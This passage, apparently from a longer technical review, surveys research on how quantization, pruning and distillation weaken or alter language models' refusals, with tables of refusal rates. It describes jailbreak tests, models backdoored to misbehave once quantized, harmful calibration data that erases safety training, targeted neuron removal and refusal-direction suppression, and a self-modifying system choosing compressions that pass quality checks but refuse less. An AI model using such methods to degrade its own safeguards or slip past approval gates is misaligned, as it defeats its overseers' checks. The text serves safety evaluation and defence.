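Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured flips and shifts separately in three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered the same prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits with greedy decoding. Two of the 16-bit originals gave identical replies when run twice, so the differences between versions came from quantization.

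The 8-bit versions served as a baseline because quantizing to 8 bits does almost no damage to a model. They predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, but only 7–35% of their replies matched token for token. On 3–10% of the prompts, the reply's label flipped between harmful and harmless. Flips in the two directions almost canceled out, so no model's rate of harmful replies shifted by more than 1.2 percentage points. At 4 bits the flip rate roughly doubled, to between 8% and 18.5%. Sampling alone causes about as many flips, since replies from two sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B were labeled differently on 18.9% of the prompts.

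In the main test, Kaya started each reply to a harmful request with eight tokens from a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. This is a hard test because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. A judge model (a language model that labels replies) labeled 18.0% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. The label changed for 101 requests. In 68 of them the reply became harmful, and in 33 it stopped being harmful, a split that would be very unlikely if quantization only added noise. The other two models showed no clear shift.

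Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which version of the model wrote each reply. The shift for Qwen2.5-3B was much larger under these labels, at 19.4 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 33). This is probably because replies were cut off after 128 tokens, often just as the model began to comply. Kaya counted such replies as harmful, while the judge often didn't. The direction of the shift is therefore better established than its size.

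Kaya then used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a model's training, and let the models begin their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Quantizing to 4 bits changed whether the model complied on 67 prompts, and on 54 of those it stopped complying. At 8 bits, the compliance rate shifted by only 1.3 points.

However, the 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so it was not better at recognizing harm. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before quantization.

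Small tests can exaggerate such shifts. In a trial with 200 other jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 percentage points more often than the original model. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

### Why the size of the error isn't enough

Kaya tested whether the particular rounding errors caused these shifts or whether any disturbance of the same size could have. Each test added an altered version of the rounding error (the difference between the 4-bit and original weights) to the original model. Some versions had the opposite sign, half the size or twice the size. Others had the same size but a random pattern, which Kaya made by shuffling the errors within each group of 64 weights or by drawing new random numbers.

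| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies after a forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rounding error | +4.8 points | −10.7 points |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Error with the opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

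The shifts grew with the actual error and changed direction when its sign changed, while the shifts from random errors averaged close to zero. The models therefore had no strong general tendency to become more or less compliant when disturbed, although individual random errors moved Llama-3.2-3B by up to 7 points in one direction or the other. Six random errors are a small sample, and neither opposite-sign result is significant by itself, but the steady trend from the opposite sign to twice the error also supports this conclusion.

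A check of text quality could easily miss such a shift. Half the error made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often but lowered the log-probability of ordinary replies by only 0.005 per token. Among the three models at 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop in the log-probability of ordinary replies and the largest shift on jailbreak prompts.

Other quantization methods round the same weights differently, so their effects differ too. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). GPTQ made Llama-3.2-3B 5.2 points less compliant. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although 12–16% of the labels flipped. A round-to-nearest version of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5 bits per weight as Q4_K_M shifted by 4.1 points, so Q4_K_M's larger size doesn't explain why it caused no significant shift.

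A self-modifying system could try many ways of rounding its weights and keep one that passes a quality test but refuses less. Attackers can already exploit rounding errors. Kaya cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues with models built to behave well at 16 bits but misbehave once quantized. A gate that approved a quantization method in general, instead of each resulting model, would let such a model through.

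### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

Developers often assume that if a model's quality is stable after quantization, its safety is too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in GGUF formats down to 2 bits and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions.

In ten of the 51 cases, refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while quality improved or dropped by no more than about 2 points. The quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. The refusal rate fell most in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, by 68 points, while its BERTScore rose by 8. It fell by 55 points in Phi-2 under GPTQ and by 16 in Mistral-7B under AWQ. A team that ran safety tests only after a clear drop in quality would probably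 have approved all ten.

Using another quality measure wouldn't fix the shortcut. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairs, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

| Format | Versions compared with an original | Versions among the ten cases | Largest change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
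| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column uses a judge model's labels, while the losses of 11 to 68 points come from a different measure of refusal, so the two sets of numbers don't match exactly. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All ten cases remained with its labels.

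AWQ and GPTQ store weights in about as many bits as Q4_K_M, but their largest changes were around 20 times as big. Some of this gap may come from the software, because the GGUF versions ran in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in other programs. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 23 points. Kaya's AWQ version of the same model ran in the same program as its original and shifted by only about 1 point. The prompts were different too, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the rounding.

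Kadadekar also looked for an easy-to-check warning sign. Models that refused less often tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on the wording of refusals flagged all ten cases and put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar chose the score's weights and thresholds using the same 45 versions, so the score may work less well on new ones.

Measurements inside the model were less useful. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal vectors that largely controls refusal, but in Kadadekar's tests this direction stayed almost the same whether or not refusals had fallen. In Kaya's tests, quantization moved the vectors along this direction about as far in some versions whose behavior stayed the same as in versions whose behavior changed.

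### Quantizing the key-value cache

A server can also quantize numbers that the model computes while it runs. For every token, each attention block produces a key and a value. The value holds the information that later tokens can take from that token. The server keeps both in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and can take up most of the memory, so servers often store it in fewer bits.

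The rounding works as it does for weights, usually with a separate grid for each token. One very large entry can therefore make the grid too coarse to distinguish the others. If one entry in a key is 100 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, the step at 4 bits is about 6.7, and all the small entries round to the same number.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested this in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits. The table gives results for six of them on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test. Each number is the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

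| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The 8-bit results come from simulated rounding to evenly spaced values. Production servers often use 8-bit floating-point formats, whose values are unevenly spaced. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one of these formats in vLLM and 7.1% with another. A gate therefore has to test the exact format the server will use.

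Worse text quality was a warning sign in only some models. Qwen-2.5-7B could no longer predict ordinary text at 4 bits, so any quality test would have caught the problem. But Mistral-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by just 3% at 4 bits.

Xu and colleagues describe Mistral-7B's result as a silent loss of 15.2% of its refusals, but new refusals offset most of that loss. The original model refused 328 of the 520 requests. With a 4-bit cache, the model complied with 50 of those 328 but refused 44 others that the original had answered, so the refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. At 3 bits, the rate was slightly higher than the original's, even though 17.1% of the original's refusals were lost. In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, the overall rate did shift, dropping from 99% to 10% at 4 bits.

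Mistral-7B with the 4-bit cache would pass a gate that limits the overall rate, but its 50 new failures would make it fail a gate that requires the candidate to refuse every request the original refused.

Quantization can also make refusals more common. On 320 harmful requests from another test, HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% with a 16-bit cache and 76.6% with a 3-bit cache. Even so, with the 3-bit cache it complied with 12% of the requests it had refused with the 16-bit cache. It also refused 30.4% of a set of harmless requests, up from 7.6%, so it had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

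### Why audits disagree

Not every audit finds a problem at 4 bits. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) quantized six models and gave them 313 harmful requests. The share of harmful replies changed by less than 3 percentage points in every model. Refusal rates stayed level or rose slightly; Qwen3-8B's rose from 75.4% to 78.9%.

Such results don't contradict the larger effects elsewhere, because the model and the format both matter, as they did in Kaya's tests.

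The measured change also depends on the prompts. Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when its replies were started for it with compliant text, and Llama-3.2-3B shifted only when it began its own replies. Refusals are more likely to flip when the original model refused by a narrow margin. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.7% of its refusals on AdvBench, where it originally refused 93% of the requests, and 12% on HarmBench, where it originally refused 65%. An audit that uses only blunt requests can therefore miss changes that would appear with harder ones.

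Audits also measure refusal in different ways. Some search for standard phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently. Prosvirnin and colleagues included a version of Qwen3-4B that developers had trained to explain why a request is illegal and offer a safe alternative. The phrase search gave it a refusal rate of 0%. In Kadadekar's study, phrase search and the judge model differed by up to 65 points on a single version.

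A mismatched baseline can also make a shift look larger than it is. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AWQ version of Llama-2-7B complied with 42.4% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original, but the two models were tested under different sampling settings. Under the settings used for the AWQ version, the original complied with 25.1%, so quantization accounts for about 17 points of the 42-point increase.

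Some audits report flips and others report shifts, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same case, such as Mistral-7B's 4-bit cache. A flip count means little without a comparison such as Kaya's 8-bit versions.

The studies also share gaps. Most tested open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The cache study included a 72-billion-parameter model but kept its weights at 16 bits, so it provides little evidence about weight quantization at that size. The studies mainly measured refusals of single requests, and far less often honesty or how models act when they use tools. Kadadekar tested truthfulness and social bias, but selected the ten cases by their loss of refusals. Xu and colleagues tested a few longer conversations in which the user gradually builds trust or changes the subject. In those conversations, with a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral-7B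 lost none.

### Repairing a quantized model

Q-resafe, proposed by Chen and colleagues, trains a quantized model to recover the original model's refusals. Both models answer the same prompts, and the method marks the original's reply as better. It then applies direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred replies more likely relative to the others. To limit side effects, it changes only the weights that most affect the replies, 60% by default, and rounds the changes to the low-bit format.

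Chen and colleagues tested the Q-resafe repair on 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B with harmful requests from AdvBench. A version made with QLoRA complied with 42.3% of the requests before the repair and 2.4% after it. A version made with LLM-QAT went from 16.9% to 1.6%. The original model complied with 0.3%, so the repair recovered most of the loss but not all. At 2 bits, the repaired model still complied with 12.4%. Its scores on two tests of general helpfulness stayed close to the original's.

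A variant for AWQ needs no training. It keeps the most important weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4. This variant complied with 25.0% of harmful requests, about the same as the original model, compared with 42.4% for ordinary AWQ under the same sampling settings. However, if it keeps the default 60% of the weights at 16 bits, the model averages 11.2 bits per weight and retains only 40% of the memory saving.

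The same study shows that calibration data can easily undo a model's safety training. QLoRA, LLM-QAT and AQLM all train the model during quantization. When the calibration data was ten harmful requests with harmful answers, the 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B complied with 71–85% of harmful requests. A system that could choose its own calibration data could therefore use quantization to retrain itself. The gate would have to fix the data in advance or treat these methods as training.

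Xu and colleagues found repairs for the key-value cache that need no training. They first measured which layers and entries caused the lost refusals. In Qwen-2.5-7B, most of the damage came from the first layers. Keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits cut the share of refusals lost at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. In Gemma-2-9B, large entries were wiping out the small ones that refusal depended on. Using a separate grid for every 64 entries cut the loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. For Mistral-7B at 4 bits, the best repair cut the loss only from 15.2% to 7.3%.

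Other methods try to prevent the damage during quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety term to the quantization objective, and *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with another round of alignment. Kadadekar, who didn't test either method, argues that their results also need direct safety tests.

The main evaluations of Q-resafe and the cache repairs measure compliance with harmful requests. A repaired model that refused nearly everything would score well on them, and so would one that refused different harmless requests than the original did. Each repair also produces a new candidate, so the gate would have to compare it with the original again, on both harmful and harmless requests.

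## What pruning does to safety behavior

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero or removes them, whereas quantization rounds them. A solver can find neurons whose removal provably leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but only in small networks with suitable activation functions. In a language model, pruning changes the function the model computes, so a gate again has to rely on tests.

In such tests, removing half of a model's weights usually harms safety-relevant behavior more than storing every weight in half as many bits. Lighter pruning sometimes makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, but at least part of that gain may come from the model being more cautious overall.

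### Choosing which weights to remove

Unstructured pruning can zero any individual weight. Semi-structured pruning must follow a pattern, such as 2:4, in which two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Some graphics processors can use this pattern to skip half the multiplications. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or transformer blocks and leaves a smaller model that runs on ordinary software.

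Unstructured pruning places the fewest limits on which weights can be removed, but it also speeds the model up the least. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that, with half of its weights removed, Llama 3.1 8B processed 2% more tokens per second under unstructured pruning and 72% more under the 2:4 pattern. A system modifying itself to run faster would therefore have little reason to choose unstructured pruning, even though it usually does less damage.

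The simplest way to choose weights is magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest. Wanda, a popular alternative, also considers the inputs. It runs calibration texts through the model, measures how large each input typically is, and gives each weight the score

|weight| × size of its input.

It then removes the lowest-scoring weights among those that feed the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has four weights and the method has to remove two of them:

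| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Input size on ordinary text | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Score on ordinary text | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Input size on harmful requests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Score on harmful requests | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Magnitude pruning removes weights 2 and 4. Wanda removes weights 3 and 4 when calibrated on ordinary text, and weights 2 and 3 when calibrated on harmful requests. Input 4 is large only when a request is harmful, so calibrating on ordinary text leads Wanda to remove the weight that carries this signal.

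SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones, much as GPTQ does for rounding errors. If the first input is always twice the third in the calibration texts, SparseGPT can remove the third weight, 0.5, and add 0.25 to the first weight without changing the neuron's sum. The sum does change on texts where the inputs aren't related this way.

### Removing half the weights

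Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of pruning and quantization in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They halved the size of three 13-billion-parameter models, either by quantizing to 8 bits or by 2:4 pruning. They then ran one test of general knowledge and eight of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and stereotypes. Quantization never lowered a score by as much as 3 points, but every pruned version lost more than 5 points on at least three of the nine tests. On toxicity, Llama 2 13B Chat lost about 32 points when pruned by magnitude or with Wanda, and 10 with SparseGPT. Similarly, in the small networks that MUC-G4 verified, pruning invalidated more of the original network's safety proof than quantization did.

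Hong and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat lost less than 5 points on every trustworthiness test at 4 bits. Some scores improved, including ethics, which rose from 54 to 76 with GPTQ and to 63 with AWQ. But some of Kadadekar's 4-bit models refused far less often than before, so 4-bit quantization isn't always so harmless. Newer results do support the finding about pruning. The table gives those of von Rad and colleagues for versions of Llama 3.1 8B with half their weights removed, and for a 4-bit AWQ version for comparison.

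| Test | Original | Wanda, unstructured | Wanda, 2:4 | SparseGPT, unstructured | SparseGPT, 2:4 | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of requests for misuse | 87.0% | 77.9% | 59.5% | 80.1% | 68.3% | 87.1% |
| Questions answered correctly from the model's own knowledge | 51.8% | 34.3% | 13.0% | 41.3% | 25.8% | 48.0% |
| Stereotype score (lower is better) | 4.6 | 26.4 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 31.8 | 2.9 |
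| School mathematics problems solved | 76.8% | 19.5% | 4.4% | 36.9% | 9.3% | 73.3% |

Pruning weakened Qwen2.5-7B's safety behavior less. The model refused 91.0% of the requests for misuse before pruning and 79–86% afterwards, and its stereotype score never rose above 8.

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that stricter patterns do more damage. The 4:8 pattern also removes half the weights, but they can be any four of every eight neighbors, so it is less strict than 2:4. With Wanda, Llama 3.1 8B's score on ethics questions fell from 81% to 75% under 4:8 and to 60% under 2:4. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 2 points under either.

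Pruning can raise a fairness score without making the model fairer. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's fairness score rose from 36% to 72% under Wanda's 2:4 pattern. Von Rad and colleagues saw a similar rise on a test designed to force the model to prefer one social group over another. They think the pruned models were probably harder to force into a choice because they had become worse at following instructions.

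A combined safety score can also hide a loss in one of its parts. Llama 3.1 8B, when pruned with Wanda to 2:4 sparsity, refused far fewer requests for misuse but kept 95.7% of its overall safety score, because its results improved on the other two parts of the score, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The jailbreak results are unreliable, since the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of the 13 replies checked.

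Von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between this safety score and general performance across 17 combinations of model and method. The faulty jailbreak scores might obscure a real relationship, but the result agrees with Kadadekar's finding that quality is a poor predictor of safety after quantization.

### Removing whole blocks

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare et al., 2026) tested structured pruning on four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The pruning removed the 12.5–25% of transformer blocks that changed their inputs least. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% after.

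These models would have failed a quality test, because they had lost nearly all their ability to call software tools or solve mathematics problems. Because of such losses, developers usually retrain a model after removing blocks. Dhoka and colleagues trained each pruned model on replies written by its unpruned version, which restored much of what the model had lost. The effect on refusals depended on which training examples they used.

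Before pruning, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B was overcautious, refusing 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The researchers' balanced safety score, which averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, was 0.73 for the original model and 0.72 for the retrained one. A gate that used only this score would not have detected that refusals of unsafe prompts had fallen by nearly half.

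### When pruned models refuse more

Light pruning can make a model refuse more harmful requests. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on 225 malicious tasks combined with ten jailbreak templates. At 20% pruning, Llama 2 Chat's refusal rate was an average of 8.5% higher than the unpruned model's across five categories of harm, but at 30% it was lower than the unpruned model's. Vicuna also refused more after moderate pruning, while Mistral, which had refused least before pruning, barely changed.

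The increase in refusals was not simply a result of damage to the models. Llama 2 Chat's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% with 20% pruning, and Hasan and colleagues counted failed attempts at a malicious task as compliance. They suggest that pruning makes a model less easily distracted by the story surrounding a request. The gain was much smaller on another set of requests, where the original model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 disguised prompts and the version with 20% pruning refused 5,706.

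Malicious prompts alone can't distinguish better judgment from general caution, which was the likelier explanation for Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of request in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, though their method was designed to remove weights that contribute to unsafe replies. They pruned about 3% of the weights in three Mistral models.

| Model | Unsafe replies, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
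|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% |

In Mistral-7B, refusals of harmless requests rose by about as many points as unsafe replies fell, so the improvement came with a large increase in general caution. In the two larger models, unsafe replies fell by more than refusals of harmless requests rose, which suggests some improvement in judgment as well. Without a similar comparison, it is unclear whether the same is true of Llama 2 Chat after ordinary pruning.

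### How exposed safety behavior is

Safety training is a small part of a language model's training. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning methods may therefore treat the weights behind refusals as unimportant and remove them while leaving the model fluent.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) provides some evidence that the calibration data matter in this way. Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to remove half the weights of two Llama chat models, calibrating on either general instructions without safety-related prompts or harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests with added strings of characters designed to defeat refusals.

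| Version | Llama 2 7B, attacks that succeeded | Llama 3 8B, attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refused requests | 13% | 4% |
| Wanda, calibrated on general instructions | 24% | 13% |

The refused requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so the advantage may be smaller on other kinds of harm. Calibration data also affects reasoning. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on reasoning problems instead of web text, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B solved 55% of school mathematics problems, up from 37%. As with quantization, a gate would therefore have to specify the calibration data in advance.

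Another approach directly protects the parts of the model most important for alignment. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat failed to refuse 35.3% of harmful prompts after an ordinary method pruned it by 30%, compared with 21.6% when those parts were protected.

Experiments that remove chosen parts of a model give stronger evidence that safety behavior depends on few components. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) reviews several studies in which disabling a few thousand neurons largely removed a model's safety behavior but hardly affected its general abilities. A very small change to a model can therefore have a large effect on safety, so the number of changed weights can't be used as a gate's test of whether a modification is safe.

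Ordinary pruning can damage other abilities more than it damages safety. After unstructured Wanda pruning removed half its weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its refusals of misuse but only a quarter of its score in school mathematics. Mathematics also declined more than refusals when Dhoka and colleagues removed whole blocks. The few components behind refusals are vulnerable mainly to changes that single them out, either through an attack or through repeated selection of candidates that refuse less.

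### A separate mechanism for harmful output

The ability to produce harmful replies also depends on few weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that support harmful replies but matter little for ordinary tasks. Removing these weights, 0.0005–0.001% of the total (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B), made three models produce much less harmful content under jailbreaks. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have this effect.

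Weights identified from one kind of harm also contributed to others. For example, removing those that supported writing malware also reduced hate speech. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, and further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. The models therefore still had the knowledge but had become worse at using it to write harmful replies.

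Pruning's largest side effect was worse instruction following, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Harmful replies became much less common even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing, so refusals don't fully explain the drop. The models often produced incoherent text instead.

Ordinary pruning could damage the weights that support refusals, those that support harmful replies, or both. This may be one reason it can raise or lower compliance, although Orgad and colleagues studied targeted removal and did not test this explanation.

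### The refusal direction after compression

Chhabra and Khalili also found that a single direction in the models' internal vectors still controlled refusal in all nine compressed models they examined. Suppressing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

Researchers locate the refusal direction at a particular layer and token position. This location stayed the same in all four quantized models but changed in four of the five pruned ones. Chhabra and Khalili link the change to the loss of safety and suggest that it helps explain why quantization is safer than pruning.

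Their own results for Llama 3 don't fit this explanation well. Successful attacks rose from 1% to 13% in the version calibrated on general instructions, where the direction's location stayed the same, but only to 4% in the version calibrated on refused requests, where the location changed. A gate that checked only the direction's location would have ranked the less safe model higher. The direction may still be useful for repairs, and Chhabra and Khalili propose a method that strengthens it in compressed models.

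### Spreading safety over more of the network

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko try to make a model's safety depend less on a few neurons before the model is pruned. Their training method identifies the neurons that contribute most to safe behavior, then gradually switches them off while training the model to keep preferring safe replies, so that other parts of the network have to take over.

The method was tested on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Targeted neuron removal became much less effective, and few jailbreaks succeeded even when an attack disabled three times as many neurons as the attack on the original model. The trained models also resisted many ordinary jailbreaks and suppression of the refusal direction, and they lost little general ability.

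These attacks concentrate on the neurons most important for safety. Ordinary pruning removes weights throughout the network, so it could still damage safety behavior that no longer depends on a few neurons.

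## What distillation passes on and what it loses

Quantization and pruning modify the original model's weights. Distillation instead trains a new model, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. The student can be much smaller or have a different architecture, so distillation can save far more memory than quantization. But the student learns the teacher's behavior only from the training examples.

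Students tend to copy their teachers imperfectly, even when a perfect copy is possible. They can lose the tendency to refuse requests while learning harmless tasks, and they can pick up habits that don't appear in the training data.

### Learning from logits or from text

Logit distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer or next token. The usual loss for one example is

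L = (1 − α)·H(y, p<sub>S</sub>) + α·KL(p<sub>T</sub> ‖ p<sub>S</sub>).

Here p<sub>T</sub> and p<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and y is the correct answer in the training data. H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives the correct answer a high probability. The KL divergence is the sum of p<sub>T</sub>·log(p<sub>T</sub>/p<sub>S</sub>) over all answers, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The weight α sets how much the teacher counts. Many versions also divide both models' logits by a temperature, which evens out the probabilities. Logits of 4 and 2 give 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, but 62% and 38% at a temperature of 4.

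At a temperature of 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal (1 − α)·y + α·p<sub>T</sub>, a weighted average of the correct answer and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer 60% and the right one 40%. With α = 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student gives the wrong answer 54% and the right one 46%, so it repeats the teacher's mistake even though the training data contains the right answer. With α = 0.5, the probabilities are 30% and 70%, so it gives the right answer.

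In sequence distillation, the teacher writes replies to a set of prompts and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This works without access to the teacher's logits, but the student gets only one token at each position. A teacher that refuses a request 99% of the time and one that refuses it 60% of the time may both write a refusal, so a single reply can't show the difference. On-policy distillation is a third method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

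### Why matching the training examples isn't enough

A student can match its teacher on every training prompt and still behave differently on others, just as the functions x and x² are equal on a training set containing only 0 and 1 but differ everywhere else. If the training set contains no jailbreaks, a low loss is little evidence of how the student handles them.

Students often fail to match the teacher even on the training examples. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. A small student network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, but a larger one that sorts color photographs into 100 classes agreed on only about 77%. Training the larger student for 5,000 passes through the images instead of 300 raised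 its agreement on the training images from 79% to only 83%.

Whether the student matched the teacher depended on its starting weights. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mix of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights, it reached nearly 100% agreement on the training images. With 25% of the teacher's weights, it got stuck in a worse solution. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training didn't help either. Training found the teacher's function only when the student started close to it. A quantized model is already close, but a smaller student can't start this way because it has no weights that correspond to the teacher's.

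*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revises these conclusions. On small training sets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more accuracy from distillation, but agreement still never reached 100%.

### How much a student takes from its teacher

Agreement alone overstates what a student has learned from its teacher, because models trained separately on the same task also agree on most inputs. Stanton and colleagues found that students distilled from one teacher often agreed with another teacher almost as much as that teacher's own students did.

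In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text to separate these effects. They compared distilled students with two controls, a model trained without a teacher and a student whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability and so contained no information. The table shows how often each kind of model disagreed with the real teacher on test data, averaged over ten models.

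| Task | No teacher | Uninformative teacher (α = 0.1) | Real teacher (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet photographs | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on distorted images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, smaller student | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Shakespeare, one character at a time | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

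In the first row, the real teacher made almost no difference. For spoken commands, the uninformative teacher produced well over half the improvement. Uninformative teachers often produced the most accurate students, so higher accuracy after distillation doesn't prove the student learned from its teacher.

When students did become clearly more like their teachers, they mostly picked up their errors. In the Shakespeare models, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where it was right. Some of this gap is expected, because separately trained models have learned the same correct answers and already tend to agree where the teacher is right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. Even so, people designing a gate should expect the teacher's faults to survive distillation.

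Distillation can also copy a specific fault. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha". In a test on normal text, the teacher produced "tha" 454 times. A student trained with α = 0.9 produced it 436 times on average, compared with 106 times for a model trained without a teacher. A student trained with α = 0.1 produced it no more often than the model without a teacher.

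These are small models, and the language models among them predict single characters, so the numbers may be different for large language models.

### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

A student model that already refuses harmful requests can refuse fewer of them after distillation, even if all the training prompts are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used ordinary instructions to distill three models into smaller ones from the same families that had already had safety training.

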